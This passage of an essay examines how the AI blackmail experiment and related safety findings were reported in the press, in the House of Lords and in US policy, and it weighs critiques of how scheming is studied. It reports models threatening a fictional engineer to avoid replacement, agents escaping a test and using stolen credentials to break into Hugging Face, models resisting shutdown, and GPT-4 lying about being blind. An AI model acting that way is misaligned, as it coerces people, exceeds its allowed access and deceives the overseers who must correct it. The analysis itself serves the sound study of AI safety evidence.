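expected cases = number of tasks × share of tasks that resemble the test × blackmail rate in such tasks

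Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million office tasks a day and resort to blackmail in 96% of the tasks that resemble the test. There would be about one case of blackmail a day if one task in 10 million resembles the test, but about one every three years if one in 10 billion does. The experiment doesn't estimate what share of tasks resemble the test.

### Text, survival and behaviour

When a deployed system has an email tool, the text it generates can be a command to send a message, and the engineer receives the threat whether or not the model meant anything by it. Someone who believes that a language model "only predicts text" may dismiss the result because the threat seems to be only words.

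The belief that a model "wants to survive" leads to a different mistake. People may expect the model to resist every shutdown and to behave well when nothing threatens it, but the experiment supports neither expectation. As with LaMDA's talk of being switched off, a model could produce a blackmail threat by drawing on its training text, without any fear of being replaced. It did not help that Anthropic's researchers described the models as having "calculated" blackmail "as the optimal path".

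People who look only for a survival instinct could also miss other dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the agents were seeking information they needed for a task, and mentions no threat to shut them down.

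On a behavioural reading, the blackmail study shows only that these versions of the models usually produced a threat when given these emails and these options. This is a weaker claim than either belief, and it leaves open whether the models wanted anything. A company could still use the finding to choose precautions that make sense on any theory of what a model is, such as keeping private emails out of an agent's reach or requiring a person to approve its messages.

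### From the press to the House of Lords

The headline on Nolan's Fortune article gave the 96% rate for cases where models' "goals or existence is threatened", which fits the survival reading. But the summary underneath explained that the experiments left the models few options, and Nolan quoted Anthropic's caveats in the article.

Some people later described the tests less carefully. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the Claude Opus 4 test, however, Anthropic had given the model access to the emails.

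David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, rejected the study on the same channel. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that the model was following instructions, not scheming. He added that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour outside a laboratory.

Sacks was right that the situation was artificial, as Anthropic had already said. If researchers revise a prompt until it produces blackmail, the final rate is also weak evidence of how models respond to ordinary prompts. But the model could have accepted being replaced instead, and even the most blackmail-prone models made no threat in 4% of runs. An agent that follows instructions can still be dangerous, because a company might give it a goal and access to company email without foreseeing that the goal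 could conflict with an employee's plans.

Lord Goldsmith raised the finding in the British House of Lords in January 2026, during a debate on how to keep advanced AI controllable. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he said that an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail its managing engineer when told it would be shut down. He presented this as a glimpse of "what losing control looks like". He said it happened in an experiment but did not mention that the engineer was fictional or that the researchers had ruled out other options for the system.

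Of the twelve members who spoke in the debate before the minister replied, only Lord Goldsmith and Lord Clement-Jones mentioned experiments on how models behave. Eight of the twelve cited warnings from particular scientists, company executives or the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. Baroness Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, claimed that an AI would not let people switch it off, and cited the plot of the film *Ex Machina* in support.

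This fits the contextual model, since these members relied largely on who was speaking. A warning from an executive is more credible if it could hurt the executive's business, but less credible if Luccioni and LaCroix are right that talk of catastrophe helps sell AI.

Campaigners also supplied some of the technical claims. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful models, for help with his speech. Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for her understanding that no technical solution to the control problem was in sight. Andreessen Horowitz had also supplied technical claims in 2023, to argue for less regulation. In a later debate, also in Hansard (2026), Lord Watson said that more than 100 members of both Houses had joined ControlAI's campaign by June 2026.

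In January the minister, Lord Leong, said that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 leading models and that its findings were helping to strengthen safeguards, including protections against cyberattacks. He did not mention the blackmail test. Safety research can be useful without public attention, because the institute works directly with AI companies. Lord Leong defended regulating most AI at the point of use and did not promise a new law on AI.

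### Apes, anecdotes and controls

Researchers at the same institute had warned against making too much of such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to sign in sentences. When he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and funding for the field then collapsed.

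Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI studies: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

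In shutdown experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts in the same way, the shutdown result may only show that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently.

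They object that the blackmail study provides little evidence of how often models would blackmail people in a less contrived setting. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Whether an experiment needs a control group depends on its purpose. A single case of blackmail is enough to refute the claim that a model's training always prevents it, so a test of that claim doesn't need one. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, a response to the criticism, Mayne argues that one demonstration can put a threat on the list of things to worry about, but that deciding how much money and effort it deserves requires evidence of how often it would happen.

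Mayne also considers the argument that frightening demonstrations are justified because they attract funding. Mayne expects them to bring in more money than they misdirect, but warns that the field may lose its credibility and that money may be drawn away from other risks. Sacks's attack suggests that the concern about credibility is realistic, since a critic could use the weaknesses of one scenario to dismiss the whole subject.

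The criticism of humanlike language is harder to assess. Summerfield and colleagues think words such as "pretending" and "willing" encourage readers to see intentions in a model. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's views. They gave Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems in two versions. One version, for example, said nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

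Across both technologies, the evidence favoured the wording having no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control and confidence in safety testing. Repeated exposure over months could still have an effect that a single session cannot test for.

The content of an article mattered more. After a separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The second result is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. If it holds, alarming coverage could weaken public confidence in the tests that safety researchers rely on. The experiment did not examine whether such a change affects what legislators do.

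### Interpretability in the US AI Action Plan

A government may find it easier to support research that promises to make AI more useful than research that suggests restricting it. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Five months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called for investment in interpretability. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Andreessen Horowitz had told lawmakers that this problem was solved.

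According to the plan, a model whose behaviour is hard to predict is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, together with the government's AI standards centre and the National Science Foundation. An official could support this programme while thinking that most fears about AI were exaggerated.

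The plan did not set a budget for the programme, so it is evidence of political support but not of spending. In Britain, Lord Leong told the Lords in January that the AI Security Institute's alignment project would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable and reliable. That project covers more than interpretability, so it is unclear how much of the money will go towards explaining models' inner workings.

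### Why so few findings have become rules

In 2026, several findings and warnings led to action in the United States, though most of it was voluntary or preliminary. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a federal security review (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Two days later, Lord Taylor told the House of Lords that the order stemmed from Anthropic's warning about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos. In August, 51 House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

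In September the researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same bill. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules after Coxon warned that AI could escape human control.

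No study has measured whether public beliefs about language models affect how much policymakers use safety research. The response to Coxon's letter does not show that they do. View counts do not measure what readers believed, the senators may have responded to the letter itself rather than to public beliefs, and the House Democrats had been demanding answers before it appeared. Researchers could test this by sending legislators' offices the same safety finding, adding a poll of constituents' beliefs for a randomly chosen half, and recording which offices asked for a briefing or cited the finding.

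Officials' own beliefs may matter more than the public's. Platformer reports that many Trump officials used to think fears about AI's capabilities were greatly overstated, but were reconsidering because of a new frontier model. Seeing what a model could do may have influenced these officials more than a change in public opinion would have.

**Commercial interest.** Companies have a reason to play down findings that support new rules they would have to follow. But companies can also gain from regulation, and critics use this to discredit the research. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Lord Young argued in the Lords in June 2026 that red tape favours large firms that can afford compliance departments. If these critics are right, a company's warning about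 its own model serves both to advertise the model and to burden the company's rivals.

Sacks's accusation may affect whether legislators listen, but it does not affect whether the blackmail results are correct, which other researchers can check by repeating the tests. In an August 2026 post quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "crisis of trust" and wrote that a marketing campaign could not end it. He thought AI companies would have to deliver the benefits they had promised, such as curing cancer. Delivering those benefits might improve people's opinion of the companies without giving them better evidence about safety.

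**Competition with China.** In January 2026 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that too much pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). This concern could explain why the US government supports interpretability research and voluntary reviews, which need not slow companies down, but resists a regulator that might. Sacks has said such an agency would make AI models wait in long queues.

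Rivalry with China works less well as an explanation for Britain. In the June debate, Baroness Alexander said that the United States fears falling behind China, whereas Britain fears holding back growth. Lord Watson complained that the British government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024 but had not introduced them two years later. A general fear of losing investment to other countries fits both cases better than rivalry with China alone. That fear is hard to separate from commercial interest, because companies can threaten to leave.

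Legislators cannot use evidence they never see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster.

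METR's agreement with Anthropic let it state its main findings about risk and disclose that there were redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a legislator's adviser would lack the material to check METR's judgement. Outside access was still valuable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

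Disclosure also depends on what employees feel free to tell evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Chan reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

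The public accounts do not show who is right. If the researchers did mishandle confidential material, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. But the researchers fear that the company's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now avoid sharing sensitive findings with METR, those findings may never reach legislators, whatever the public believes about AI.
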